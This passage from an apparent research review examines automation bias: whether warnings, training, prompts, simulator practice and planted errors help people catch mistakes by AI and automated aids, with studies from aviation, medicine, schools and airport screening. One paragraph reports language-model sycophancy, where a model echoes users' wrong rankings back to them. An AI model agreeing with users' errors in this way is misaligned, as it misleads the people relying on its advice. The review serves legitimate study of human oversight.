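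The third experiment was a planned repetition of the second, and the same warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still protected people afterwards, because the warned group's later error rate did not differ significantly from that of people who had never used the AI, while the unwarned group's did. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other then. Averaged over the second and third experiments, warned people followed about 24% of the wrong suggestions and unwarned people about 32%. The benefit is probably real but modest, given that people working alone almost always avoided these errors.

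Unlike the text about ChatGPT, these warnings did not noticeably increase false alarms. Participants misclassified only about 1–2% of the images the AI got right, whether or not they had read a warning. This is probably because they could settle any doubt by looking at the picture. The AI's errors also followed a pattern, so participants who noticed one could watch for similar ones. Students working on difficult maths puzzles had neither advantage.

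Puppart and Aru's study had only 36 students, so its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points in the acceptance of wrong solutions to a rise of about 13. That range includes benefits as large as those in Vicente and Matute's first two experiments. Puppart and Aru also cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce overreliance. In one, by Chiang and Yin, the text warned that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data. Such a warning is more useful than a general one because it specifies when to be suspicious.

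Encouraging general suspicion can even do harm. According to TRR 318, a German research centre, Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau ran two image-classification experiments in which the AI's advice got worse over time. Calls for scepticism did not improve people's performance and tended to make it worse.

### Teaching people how to evaluate an answer

A longer course can teach a method of checking as well as the need to check. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop on language models, tested in a French middle school. Pupils learned why these models make mistakes and discussed common faults in the models' answers. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

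Two days later, 116 pupils solved six science problems with an AI chatbot. Of these, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information. The workshop group accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, and the other group accepted 66.7%. Both groups accepted complete prompts about equally often. After using an incomplete prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. The workshop pupils' judgements of whether an answer was correct also depended more on whether the prompt was good, and their final scores were slightly higher.

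This looks more like an improvement in judgement than a general rise in suspicion. But the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than pupils at random, and another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The results may partly reflect differences between the classes or in who turned up. The test also came only two days after the workshop. Most of its measures concern how pupils questioned the AI, and a well-informed professional could ask an excellent question and still miss a plausible error in the reply.

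Better questions can still reduce the number of errors that users need to catch. Language models tend to agree with what a user already believes, which is called sycophancy. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) taught people about AI and prompting before they worked on a ranking task with a language model. Afterwards, the model less often copied a user's wrong ranking back to them, so its advice improved. But users' mistakes still appeared in its answers. Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that teaching users may not be enough and that the systems need to change too.

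Workplace instructions often stress responsibility as well as the risk of error. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, compared the two in an experiment where people selected job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. People told about possible system errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly and rated their own decisions more highly. Telling people they were responsible for the decision had neither effect. Across all participants, those who checked more tended to select more suitable applicants, but this correlation does not prove that the extra checking prompted by the warning improved decisions. The responsibility result fits Mosier and colleagues' finding that telling pilots they would be held accountable made no significant difference.

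### Students and pilots with an unreliable aid

Aviation psychologists compared several kinds of instruction in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes experiments in which students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and recommended which button to press. The students knew that the aid could miss events or recommend the wrong button, and that the gauges and map were always right.

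People can expect many errors from an aid and still follow most of its wrong directives. In one experiment with 80 students, the aid missed six events out of 100. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it overlooked only 0.18. When the aid gave six wrong directives, students followed 3.92 of them on average, even though they underestimated its accuracy. They thought about 82% of its directives were correct, when the true figure was 94%.

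The next experiment tested whether better instructions or a second person would help. It involved 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and 96 in pairs. All of them learned that the aid was imperfect, but the rest of the instructions came in three versions:

- Some learned that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map.
- Others learned that they must check every directive.
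- The rest also had to check every directive, but first learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to prevent them.

For half of the students in each group, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive.

Only the explanation of automation bias made a significant difference. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.31 among those told only that they must check and 3.84 among those told that they could check. The trained students made about a third fewer commission errors than the last group but still followed 43% of the wrong directives. The results do not show whether they also ignored more correct directives, so some of the improvement may have come from a greater willingness to reject directives in general.

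None of the measures reduced omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, whatever their instructions. This makes sense if the training mainly taught them to look at a gauge after receiving a directive, since the aid gives no directive for an event it misses.

Accounts of this training's effects differ. A 1998 conference paper by the same research group said it reduced omission errors among students. But in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology* that it reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The NASA report, which contains the averages and statistical tests, agrees with the 2000 article. All three probably describe the same experiment, in which case the 1998 statement is either a mistake or based on an earlier analysis.

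The second person did not help with either type of error. However, the co-pilots also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties, so they could not give the gauges their full attention. A colleague whose only job was to check the aid might have caught more errors.

Professional pilots also make these errors. Mosier and colleagues had already found automation bias in pilots flying alone, and Skitka writes that a companion simulator study at NASA found it in two-person professional crews. That study had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it could not show whether the second pilot helped. The evidence that explaining automation bias reduces commission errors comes from the students, who were learning an unfamiliar task for course credit. Pilots have far more experience checking instruments, so the same explanation might teach them little.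 But they also know what the instruments mean, which could help them act on it.

### Whether training can prevent automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The table compares this conclusion with the experiments that included a group given less instruction.

| Experiment | Instruction | Wrong advice followed, with instruction | Wrong advice followed, without it | Correct advice rejected |
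|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Explanation of automation bias | 43% | 64% | Not reported |
| Puppart and Aru | Text about ChatGPT | 49% | 56% | Rose from 19% to 37% |
| Vicente and Matute, experiment 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 29% | About 1–2% in both groups |
| Vicente and Matute, experiment 2 | General warning | 17% | 30% | About 1–2% in both groups |
| Vicente and Matute, experiment 3 | General warning | 32% | 35% | About 1–2% in both groups |

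If "prevent" means eliminate, the verdict still holds. In every row, people still followed a substantial share of the wrong advice after instruction. Even the lowest share, 13%, came from a task with only two possible answers and clearly visible evidence.

But the verdict is misleading if people take it to mean that instruction is useless. Ten years earlier, Skitka and colleagues had found that training reduced commission errors by about a third, and the proportional reductions were larger in Vicente and Matute's first two experiments. The instructed group followed less of the wrong advice in every experiment in the table, although the differences in the second and last rows were not significant. The verdict is more convincing for omission errors, which Skitka's training did not reduce.

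These experiments are also limited as evidence about professional training because their participants were students or online workers, the instruction took minutes, and the test followed immediately. None tested whether a warning still works after hundreds of correct outputs. Its effect could easily fade, since each correct output gives people another reason to think the warning doesn't apply. The physicians' course was much more substantial, but the study had no untrained group, so it can't establish whether the training helped. This evidence also doesn't cover training in which people experience the machine's failures themselves, which may have different effects from being told about them.

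### Reminders and pauses at the moment of decision

In Skitka's experiment, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive and had no effect, even though a reminder that appears with each output should avoid the problem of fading. The word looked the same whether the directive was right or wrong, so students gained nothing by paying attention to it. Most of the directives would also have been correct, making the reminder like a repeated false alarm.

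A stronger measure is to make people do something before they can accept an output, such as wait, give their own answer or respond to a question about the machine's reasoning. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), summarising earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, report that such measures reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations of the AI's answer did. But the most effective measures were often the ones people found most frustrating.

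Ghosh and colleagues tested two kinds of question with 214 online participants who reviewed AI-assisted writing. For each of five tasks, such as analysing product reviews or restructuring meeting minutes, participants saw a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had produced in advance. The researchers made sure three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step, which also affected the draft. Participants judged whether the work was ready to use, answered their group's questions, then judged the work again and gave written feedback.

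One group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan. Another had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

People who examined assumptions accepted the fewest faulty outputs, and people who considered what might go wrong accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that just clicked "Proceed". Answering both kinds of question also didn't help significantly. So the experiment shows that the choice of question matters, but not firmly that either question is better than none.

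A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, is hard to interpret. Ghosh and colleagues report that the question about assumptions lowered the odds of accurate feedback by more than half compared with no question, but in the raw results the group asked that question was the most accurate. The analysis also reverses the raw finding that people were less accurate on tasks with errors. Both reversals would make sense if the statistical model actually predicted inaccurate feedback, in which case the question helped considerably. Otherwise, the question made feedback less accurate. Until this is resolved, it is safest to treat the benefit over no question as unproven.

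The participants found the what-if question more helpful, although it was associated with the highest overreliance. An organisation that chooses reminders by asking staff which they prefer could therefore end up with the wrong one.

The question about assumptions may have worked better because participants chose from possible assumptions that GPT-4o had written for each step of the plan, which gave them something specific to compare with the task. The what-if question used a standard template and left them to think of the problem themselves. Ghosh and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the kind of thinking each question encourages, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

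The evidence for simply making people wait is weaker. In Puppart and Aru's experiment, students who spent longer on wrong solutions accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41), but students who spent longer on correct solutions also rejected more of them (0.35). This suggests that extra time made students less inclined to accept any solution, right or wrong, although they may instead have taken longer because they already had doubts. In the search experiments that Becker and colleagues reviewed, a compulsory delay did not remove the prevalence effect.

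The most encouraging result for physicians comes from a reminder that changed from case to case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time every physician saw planted errors, in three of the six recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

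Unlike the word "Verify", the traffic light showed physicians which recommendations to check more closely. But the light is in effect a second assistant, and it can also be wrong. If the three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the wrong recommendation will get a green light, and a physician may accept it more readily than with no light. The 2026 trial's overall difference does not show how often this happened, or how much of the benefit came from the traffic lights rather than from the information about ChatGPT's general accuracy.

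The trial is therefore better evidence for giving checkers more information than for reminding them to be careful. Both groups had already had AI training, and adding cues to the display still raised their scores.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act relies on both training and awareness. As adopted in 2024, Article 4 requires organisations that develop or use AI systems to take measures to give their staff a sufficient level of AI literacy. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with one for the Commission and member states to encourage such measures. It also proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, including the requirements for human oversight. The final form of these changes will determine who must organise training and by when.

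Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as some used in medicine, recruitment and criminal justice. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, known as automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names. As far as they know, Article 14 is also the first provision of EU law to name any cognitive bias. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

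Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division of duties does not match the causes of the problem. The provider has to make awareness possible, but automation bias arises in the deployer's workplace. For example, a provider can explain the bias well in its manual, but a hospital can still give its doctors too many scans to check properly. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer was biased requires knowing what the overseer should have decided, and many decisions have no clear right answer. They suggest that the technical standards implementing the Act should refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

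The explanation of automation bias in Skitka's experiment is the tested measure closest to what Article 14 describes. It reduced commission errors, so requiring awareness has some value. But students who had just heard the explanation still followed 43% of the wrong directives and missed as many unannounced events as the other participants. Awareness alone is therefore unlikely to make human oversight reliable. To find out whether oversight works in a particular hospital or court, a regulator would learn more by measuring how many of the system's errors staff catch, and how many correct outputs they reject, than by checking whether they attended a course.

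## Practice with machine failures in the simulator

In a simulator, people can see a machine fail instead of only being warned that it can. Psychologists in Berlin tested whether people check a machine more carefully after seeing it fail. They did, but mainly for the kind of failure they had already seen. This limits how much airlines' methods can help people who use general-purpose AI, because its failures change from one version to the next.

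### The Berlin simulation

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes the simulation, called AutoCAMS. Participants look after a spacecraft's life-support system, which normally keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set limits by itself. Occasionally a part such as a valve or sensor breaks, a red light comes on, and an automated aid names the fault. The participant then decides whether to order the matching repair, which takes 60 seconds. If it was the wrong repair, the light stays red and the participant has to control the system by hand until the right one is finished.

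Participants can check each diagnosis against the system's own readings. Two to four readings are enough to confirm or reject most diagnoses, though for the hardest faults the participant must also adjust the system and see how it responds. The readings stay hidden until the participant clicks on a tank, flow meter or graph, and disappear after ten seconds. Meanwhile, the participant has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears.

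The computer logs every click. The researchers worked out beforehand which readings each diagnosis required, so they could calculate how many of those readings a person had opened before accepting the diagnosis. This let them measure how carefully people checked correct diagnoses, as well as whether they accepted wrong ones.

### Protection against the failure people had met

In an early experiment with 24 participants, researchers told everyone that the aid could fail, and half also saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. That half later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. About a fifth of all participants, roughly five people, still accepted a wrong diagnosis in the test. That is too few to show reliably whether the training reduced such errors.

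The training also had no apparent effect on how closely people watched the system while the aid reported no fault. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, therefore ran the opposite experiment, in which the aid failed to raise the alarm during training. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one for not following instructions. The students learned to find and manage faults by hand in a four-hour session. On another day they learned to use the aid, and the researchers warned them all that it could fail and told them to cross-check the system.

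Ten faults occurred during this second round of training. Half of the students had an aid that gave no alarm for two of the ten, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had detected the faults. The other half had an aid that worked perfectly. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

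| Measure | Met missed alarms in training | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 18% | 22% |

The percentages for the first missed alarm appear to come from two of eleven people and eight of ten. They are imprecise, but a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

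By the second missed alarm, the warned students had caught up with the trained ones. They had apparently learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from the training. Such training is therefore most valuable where the first failure could be disastrous, and less so where people can safely learn on the job.

To learn on the job, people also have to find out that they missed something. In the simulation, an overlooked fault pushed a reading far outside its normal range, so most students probably discovered their mistake. A radiologist who overlooks a cancer because the AI did not mark it may find out years later or never.

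The training did not help students reject the wrong diagnosis. Of the 23 students, 74% accepted it, and those who did were split almost equally between the two groups. Both groups had opened about 60% of the relevant readings when they checked the aid's earlier diagnoses. Students who later rejected the wrong diagnosis had opened 89%, while those who accepted it had opened 49%.

Each kind of training made people check one function of the aid more carefully but did not change how they checked the other. Bahner and colleagues consider this selectivity desirable because a person who distrusts only the faulty part of a machine does not waste effort on the rest. But it also means a course has to include failures of every function that matters. Similarly, explaining automation bias to Skitka's students reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors.

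### How long one failure is remembered

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested how a single wrong diagnosis affects later checking. The 88 participants, again engineering students, first had to pass a test of finding faults by hand. The researchers told all of them that the aid was reliable but not perfect and that they should always check its diagnoses. For half of them, the first diagnosis was wrong. The aid was then right either 5 or 20 times in a row before giving a wrong final diagnosis. The table shows how many participants accepted that final diagnosis.

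| Earlier experience | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Encountering an earlier failure cut acceptance of the wrong diagnosis by more than three quarters. But the size of the effect is uncertain because so few people made this error. One more error among those who had encountered an earlier failure would have made the difference statistically insignificant.

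The early failure had a more lasting effect on checking than on trust. Among people who worked with the aid for two hours, those who met an early failure trusted it much less at first, and their trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But they kept checking, and over the two hours they opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% among people who had seen no failure. An organisation that surveyed only its staff's trust in a machine could therefore wrongly conclude that they were no longer acting on the lesson.

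These results seem to conflict with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review also from 2010, which states that training cannot prevent automation bias. Manzey co-wrote both the review and the paper reporting the experiment. In 2012, Manzey and colleagues suggested that operators' training should reflect the value of experiencing real failures.

It is less clear why the experience works. A student who sees the aid miss two of ten faults learns that it fails often, while a student who hears only that it can fail may assume that it rarely does. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a higher estimate of the error rate, which gives people good reason to check more. Researchers could test this by telling the warned group how often the aid would fail, which none of these experiments did.

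If an assistant makes one error in a thousand outputs at work but fails once in five during a course, trainees will greatly overestimate the risk. After months of correct output, they could lower their estimate and lose the benefit of the course. The effect might last longer if the course taught them how to recognise a fault, because that knowledge stays useful however rare the fault is.

### Looking at the evidence and missing it

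Eleven people accepted the final wrong diagnosis in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment. The researchers immediately stopped the simulation and asked them what they had checked and what the readings had shown. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Only one person knew the readings contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

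Three of the four who misreported the readings said the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much lower. A normal flow would have fitted the aid's diagnosis. They seem to have looked at the display without taking in the number, and then remembered what the diagnosis had led them to expect. Or they may have read the number correctly and misremembered it after making their decision.

The other experiment in Manzey and colleagues' 2012 article supports the idea that people looked without taking in the information. Of its 56 engineering students, 14 worked without an aid and 42 used one of three versions of it. The simplest version only gave a diagnosis, another also recommended what to do, and the most automated one carried out the repair once the student agreed. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

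Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, and the aid's level of automation made no significant difference. 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly, so most of the 18 could probably have found the answer alone.

Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed. When the diagnosis was wrong, the students who caught the error spent more time on each reading than they had before, while those who accepted it kept to their usual pace. This suggests that the students who caught the error noticed the contradiction and stopped to work it out, and that the others checked only superficially.

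Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had all the disproving evidence on screen beforehand, so an employer who logged every click would have recorded their checks as complete.

The three routes to error probably need different remedies. People who skip readings may need more time or an easier check. Students in the 2012 experiment opened 98% of the necessary readings for the simplest faults, but completed 91% of the necessary steps for the hardest ones. People who look at the readings without taking them in might do better if they had to write each one down before accepting a diagnosis. People who see the contradiction and still accept the diagnosis need a reason, or permission, to overrule the machine. The Berlin group tested none of these remedies.

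Participants in Berlin rarely accepted an answer they knew was contradicted, perhaps because the readings ruled out the wrong diagnosis so clearly. This may be more common in medicine, where evidence is often ambiguous. The radiology residents who rated a lesion correctly and then chose the AI's mistaken plan seem to have done something similar.

The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it got almost 100% of the faults that the aid diagnosed correctly right, compared with about 91% for students without it. Including the fault the aid misdiagnosed, students with the aid were right on about 98% of the faults. They also rarely rejected a correct diagnosis.

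These participants were all students who had learned to find faults by hand only days earlier, so their skills were fresh. The researchers also measured the effects within hours, but Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects develop over months and years in real workplaces.

### When pilots know what is coming

Airlines have long used simulators to train pilots to handle failures, but a failure is much easier to handle when the pilot expects it. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) found that airline pilots responded well to abnormal events presented as in routine training, but less reliably when the same events came unexpectedly. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) similarly compared pilots who anticipated an aerodynamic stall with pilots who were surprised by one. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. This research suggests that skills learned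 in predictable sessions can fail when the event comes as a surprise.

The same researchers then tested a different way to practise. Twenty airline pilots practised handling engine and rudder failures in a simulated twin-engine light aircraft, a type they did not know well. Ten pilots repeated the same failures in blocks and knew what would go wrong. For the other ten, the researchers mixed the failures and varied details such as timing and wind. These pilots knew only that something would fail, and learned what it was after the first of each pair of runs. Both groups made 14 practice runs and flew for about half an hour.

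In the test that followed, one engine gradually lost power during take-off, and later the rudder became much less effective. Pilots had to work out how to land with both problems, which neither group had practised. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in flight.

During varied practice, pilots took longer to work out what had failed, but they seem to have learned principles they could apply to a new problem. However, the groups were small, and because the test came right after the practice, the experiment does not show how long the advantage lasts.

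Another test in the same experiment was closer to catching an assistant's error. The aircraft was fine, but its airspeed indicator read further and further below the true speed. Pilots with varied practice took an average of 118 seconds to identify the problem and the others took 136 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had expected no difference, because neither group had practised with false readings. Practising a variety of failures of one kind therefore did not clearly help pilots identify a failure of another kind.

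### What regulators ask of pilots

In 2009, the crew of Colgan Air Flight 3407 wrongly responded to an unexpected stall by pulling back on the controls, overriding an automatic safety system. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* cites the fatal crash as an example of how surprise can lead even trained pilots to make mistakes.

US rules adopted in 2013 require airlines to train pilots to monitor the flight more effectively. Pilots must also practise flying by hand at low speed and without reliable airspeed readings. They must practise recovering from full stalls and other upsets, in which the aircraft's position or speed becomes abnormal. European rules also require training in preventing and recovering from upsets. Landman and colleagues noted in 2017 that new rules recommended including surprise in this training.

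Professionals may need separate training in handling surprise. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (2026), pilots who were more severely startled by simulated events processed information more slowly. *Startle Effect Management* (Field, Boland and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple technique for pilots to use after a surprise and a training session to teach it. A Dutch aerospace laboratory and the airline KLM developed the training for the European regulator.

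Testing has been slower to change. In 2018, the checks that pilots must pass to keep flying a type of aircraft still had to use standardised scenarios, and airlines could make preparation for them just as predictable. A pilot could therefore pass regularly without ever showing how they would respond to an unexpected failure.

These rules mostly cover flying the aircraft after something has gone wrong. Except for the training in monitoring and unreliable airspeed, they have little to do with recognising wrong information from a machine that seems to be working. That is the main skill a professional needs when checking an AI's diagnosis or program.

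### What users of general AI lack

Aviation can use this kind of training because its failures are well understood and change slowly. *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* describes tests of three ways to reproduce a full stall in a Boeing 737 simulator. Test pilots who had stalled the real aircraft first judged whether the simulation was realistic, and airline pilots took part in a second phase. This work is worth doing because a 737 will stall in much the same way next year. Airlines can also bring the same pilots back regularly, and regulators can ground those who fail.

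People who use a general-purpose language model have no comparable simulator or recurrent test. The same person may ask it to summarise a contract and to write a program, its errors in the two tasks can have little in common, and even its developer cannot list all the ways it will fail.

Some professional assistants are closer to aircraft in that they change rarely. A hospital whose scan-reading program stays the same for a year could collect the program's real mistakes and have radiologists practise on them. The collection would need to include both lesions the program missed and harmless ones it marked, since the Berlin results suggest that practice with one kind of error does little to help people catch the other. When the supplier updated the program, the hospital would need to check whether the collection still matched the program's errors.

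### After seeing a generative AI fail

Recent experiments with generative AI show that people respond to failures they have seen, but not that they get better at catching later ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The researchers arranged for the tool to fail one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, and earned 50 cents each time it produced the right diagram.

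People who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24 cents, and those who had seen five bid 21 cents. A risk-neutral person should bid 50 cents multiplied by the chance of success. If people bid this way, they expected the tool to succeed 54%, 48% and 42% of the time, compared with the 90%, 70% and 50% they had seen in the demonstration. A difference of 40 percentage points in the success rate they saw changed their expectations by only about 12 points. People in all three groups may have bid cautiously because they now had to write the instructions themselves.

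Whether the tool had failed on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference to the average bid. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple tasks to put people off more because they are more surprising. The averages do not show whether people learned which diagrams to avoid, which would matter more for catching errors than a lower overall opinion of the tool.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes scepticism about an AI's errors from verification and reliance. The bids measure reliance, but a person could use a tool less often after seeing it fail and still accept its mistakes when they do use it. In Berlin, the benefit came from people who kept using the aid but checked it more thoroughly. Anthis and colleagues gave their participants no output to check.

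The quiz teams that Gor and colleagues studied come closer, since they got better at choosing between two AIs as they saw whether the answers were right. But they worked with the same assistants throughout. None of these experiments trained professionals on a language model's failures and then counted how many of its later errors they caught.

If practice protects people mainly against familiar failures, an update can weaken that protection even when it makes the assistant more accurate. Suppose trained staff catch 80% of the kinds of error they have practised and 25% of other kinds, roughly the contrast between missed alarms and wrong diagnoses in the 2008 experiment. The table applies these rates to an assistant that makes 100 errors a month before an update.

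| Assistant | Familiar errors | Unfamiliar errors | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80 | 20 | 69 | 31 |
| Update fixes most familiar errors | 20 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Update also adds new kinds of error | 20 | 40 | 26 | 34 |

The first update lowers the catch rate from 69% to about 53%, but fewer errors get through because the assistant makes far fewer. In the last row, the assistant makes 40% fewer errors than it did originally, but staff miss more errors than they did then. Developers are especially likely to fix well-known errors, which are also the ones a course is most likely to include.

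Trainers could repeat the training with new failures after each update, as long as someone can find those failures quickly enough. They could also have professionals practise checks that do not depend on the version, such as looking up a cited source or working out a result independently. Varied practice worked for pilots, which gives some reason to think that people can learn principles as well as particular faults. But those pilots applied their principles to a new combination of engine and rudder problems, and a new version of a language model may fail in ways that are much less similar to the old failures.

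## Planted errors and feedback in daily work

Simulator training happens away from the job, and its benefit may fade over time or when the assistant changes. An organisation can instead plant known errors in real work without telling the checker where they are. A program then records whether the checker objected, shows them the result immediately and removes the error. Checkers therefore see errors more often than they would from the assistant alone, and they learn about misses they might otherwise never discover.

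### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Airport screeners examine X-ray images of luggage for bombs, guns and knives, which almost never appear. Threat image projection adds a prerecorded image of such an item to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that airports do this to about 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns immediately whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the fictional item. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. EU rules require extra training for screeners who catch too few planted items, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

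A comparison by Catchpole and colleagues is the most direct evidence that the system improves detection. As Becker and colleagues describe it, detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not, and screeners found the work more engaging. However, the airports that adopted the system may also have differed in their training, staff or equipment.

Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted items that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. The airport planted items in 2.9% of bags, and the average catch rate rose over the period. Screeners may have become better at finding weapons, or they may have come to recognise the images. Each type of X-ray machine had a library of about 1,000 images, showing some 250 items from four angles. The airport replaced as little as 10% of the images a year. The study had no comparison group without planted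 items.

Screeners who caught more planted items also did better in the airport's covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. In 1,184 covert tests involving luggage, screeners found 79% of the items, and the odds of finding one rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in a screener's planted-item score. But screeners caught a larger share of planted items than of smuggled ones, so a score of 90% on planted items does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real threats.

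Public evidence from the United States is thin. *Threat Image Projection*, a web page from the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), describes the system as a way to keep officers "focused and attentive". *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, found that TSA's data on planted images were incomplete for every year from 2009 to 2014 and that TSA had not analysed the data nationally. The public version of the report leaves out the scores.

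### Where people look after seeing planted targets

Becker and colleagues' laboratory experiments show more clearly why planting can work. In the first, 102 students searched for a T among similar shapes, and 10% of the ordinary displays contained one. The researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either scattered through the session or in a single block. Both arrangements helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays.

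In a later experiment, 32 students searched for either a T or an O while a camera tracked their eyes. Planted targets raised their catch rate from 68.0% to 75.6%. The share of targets they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, while the share they looked at but failed to recognise did not change significantly. The students also tended to look first at shapes that resembled the target planted most often. Planting therefore seems to have worked mainly by changing where the students looked.

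The same mechanism limits the benefit. In another experiment with two targets, students became no better at finding a target that never appeared among the planted ones. They found more of the frequently planted targets even without feedback, but improved on the rarely planted ones only with it. Someone who misses a planted target and is never told has no reason to think that such targets are common.

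False alarms were so rare that the lack of an increase is, on its own, weak evidence that sensitivity improved. A shift in the criterion that raised the catch rate from 60% to 70% might raise the false alarm rate from just 1% to 2%, which would be easy to overlook. The eye-tracking results are stronger evidence.

The experiments also used far more planted targets than airports do. Planted displays made up 17% to 25% of the displays the students saw. It is unclear how much of the benefit would remain if only one display in 30 were planted.

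### Balanced feedback on blood cells

Some checking involves no search. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping and colleagues (2026) showed people one white blood cell at a time and asked them to decide whether it was a blast, meaning a cancerous cell, so their mistakes could not come from looking in the wrong part of a crowded image.

The laboratory data came from 96 students. They knew what share of the images in each set showed blasts, but received no feedback after the practice rounds. As blasts became rarer, the students missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. When blasts made up 10% of images, individuals missed an average of 51.1% of the blasts.

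Majority voting made the miss rate worse. If each person independently recognises a blast with probability q, a majority of three recognises it with probability

q³ + 3q²(1 − q),

which is lower than q whenever q is below one half. With q at 48.9%, the formula predicts that a vote among three people raises the miss rate from 51.1% to 51.6%. A vote among seven, the largest number the researchers used, would raise it to about 52.4%. These are small increases, but an organisation that pays for seven opinions expects a large improvement. Voting did reduce misses when blasts made up 25% of images. More reviewers can correct one another's random mistakes, but not a reluctance to object that most of them share.

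The field experiment tested whether feedback could change that reluctance, using DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for cash prizes by labelling medical images. On a third of the images, the 290 participants learned the right answer after each response, and only these images counted towards the prizes. Blasts appeared in 20% of the feedback images for some participants and in 50% for others. Participants received no feedback on the remaining two thirds, where 20% of the images showed blasts. Some participants answered yes or no, while others used a slider to say how likely a blast was.

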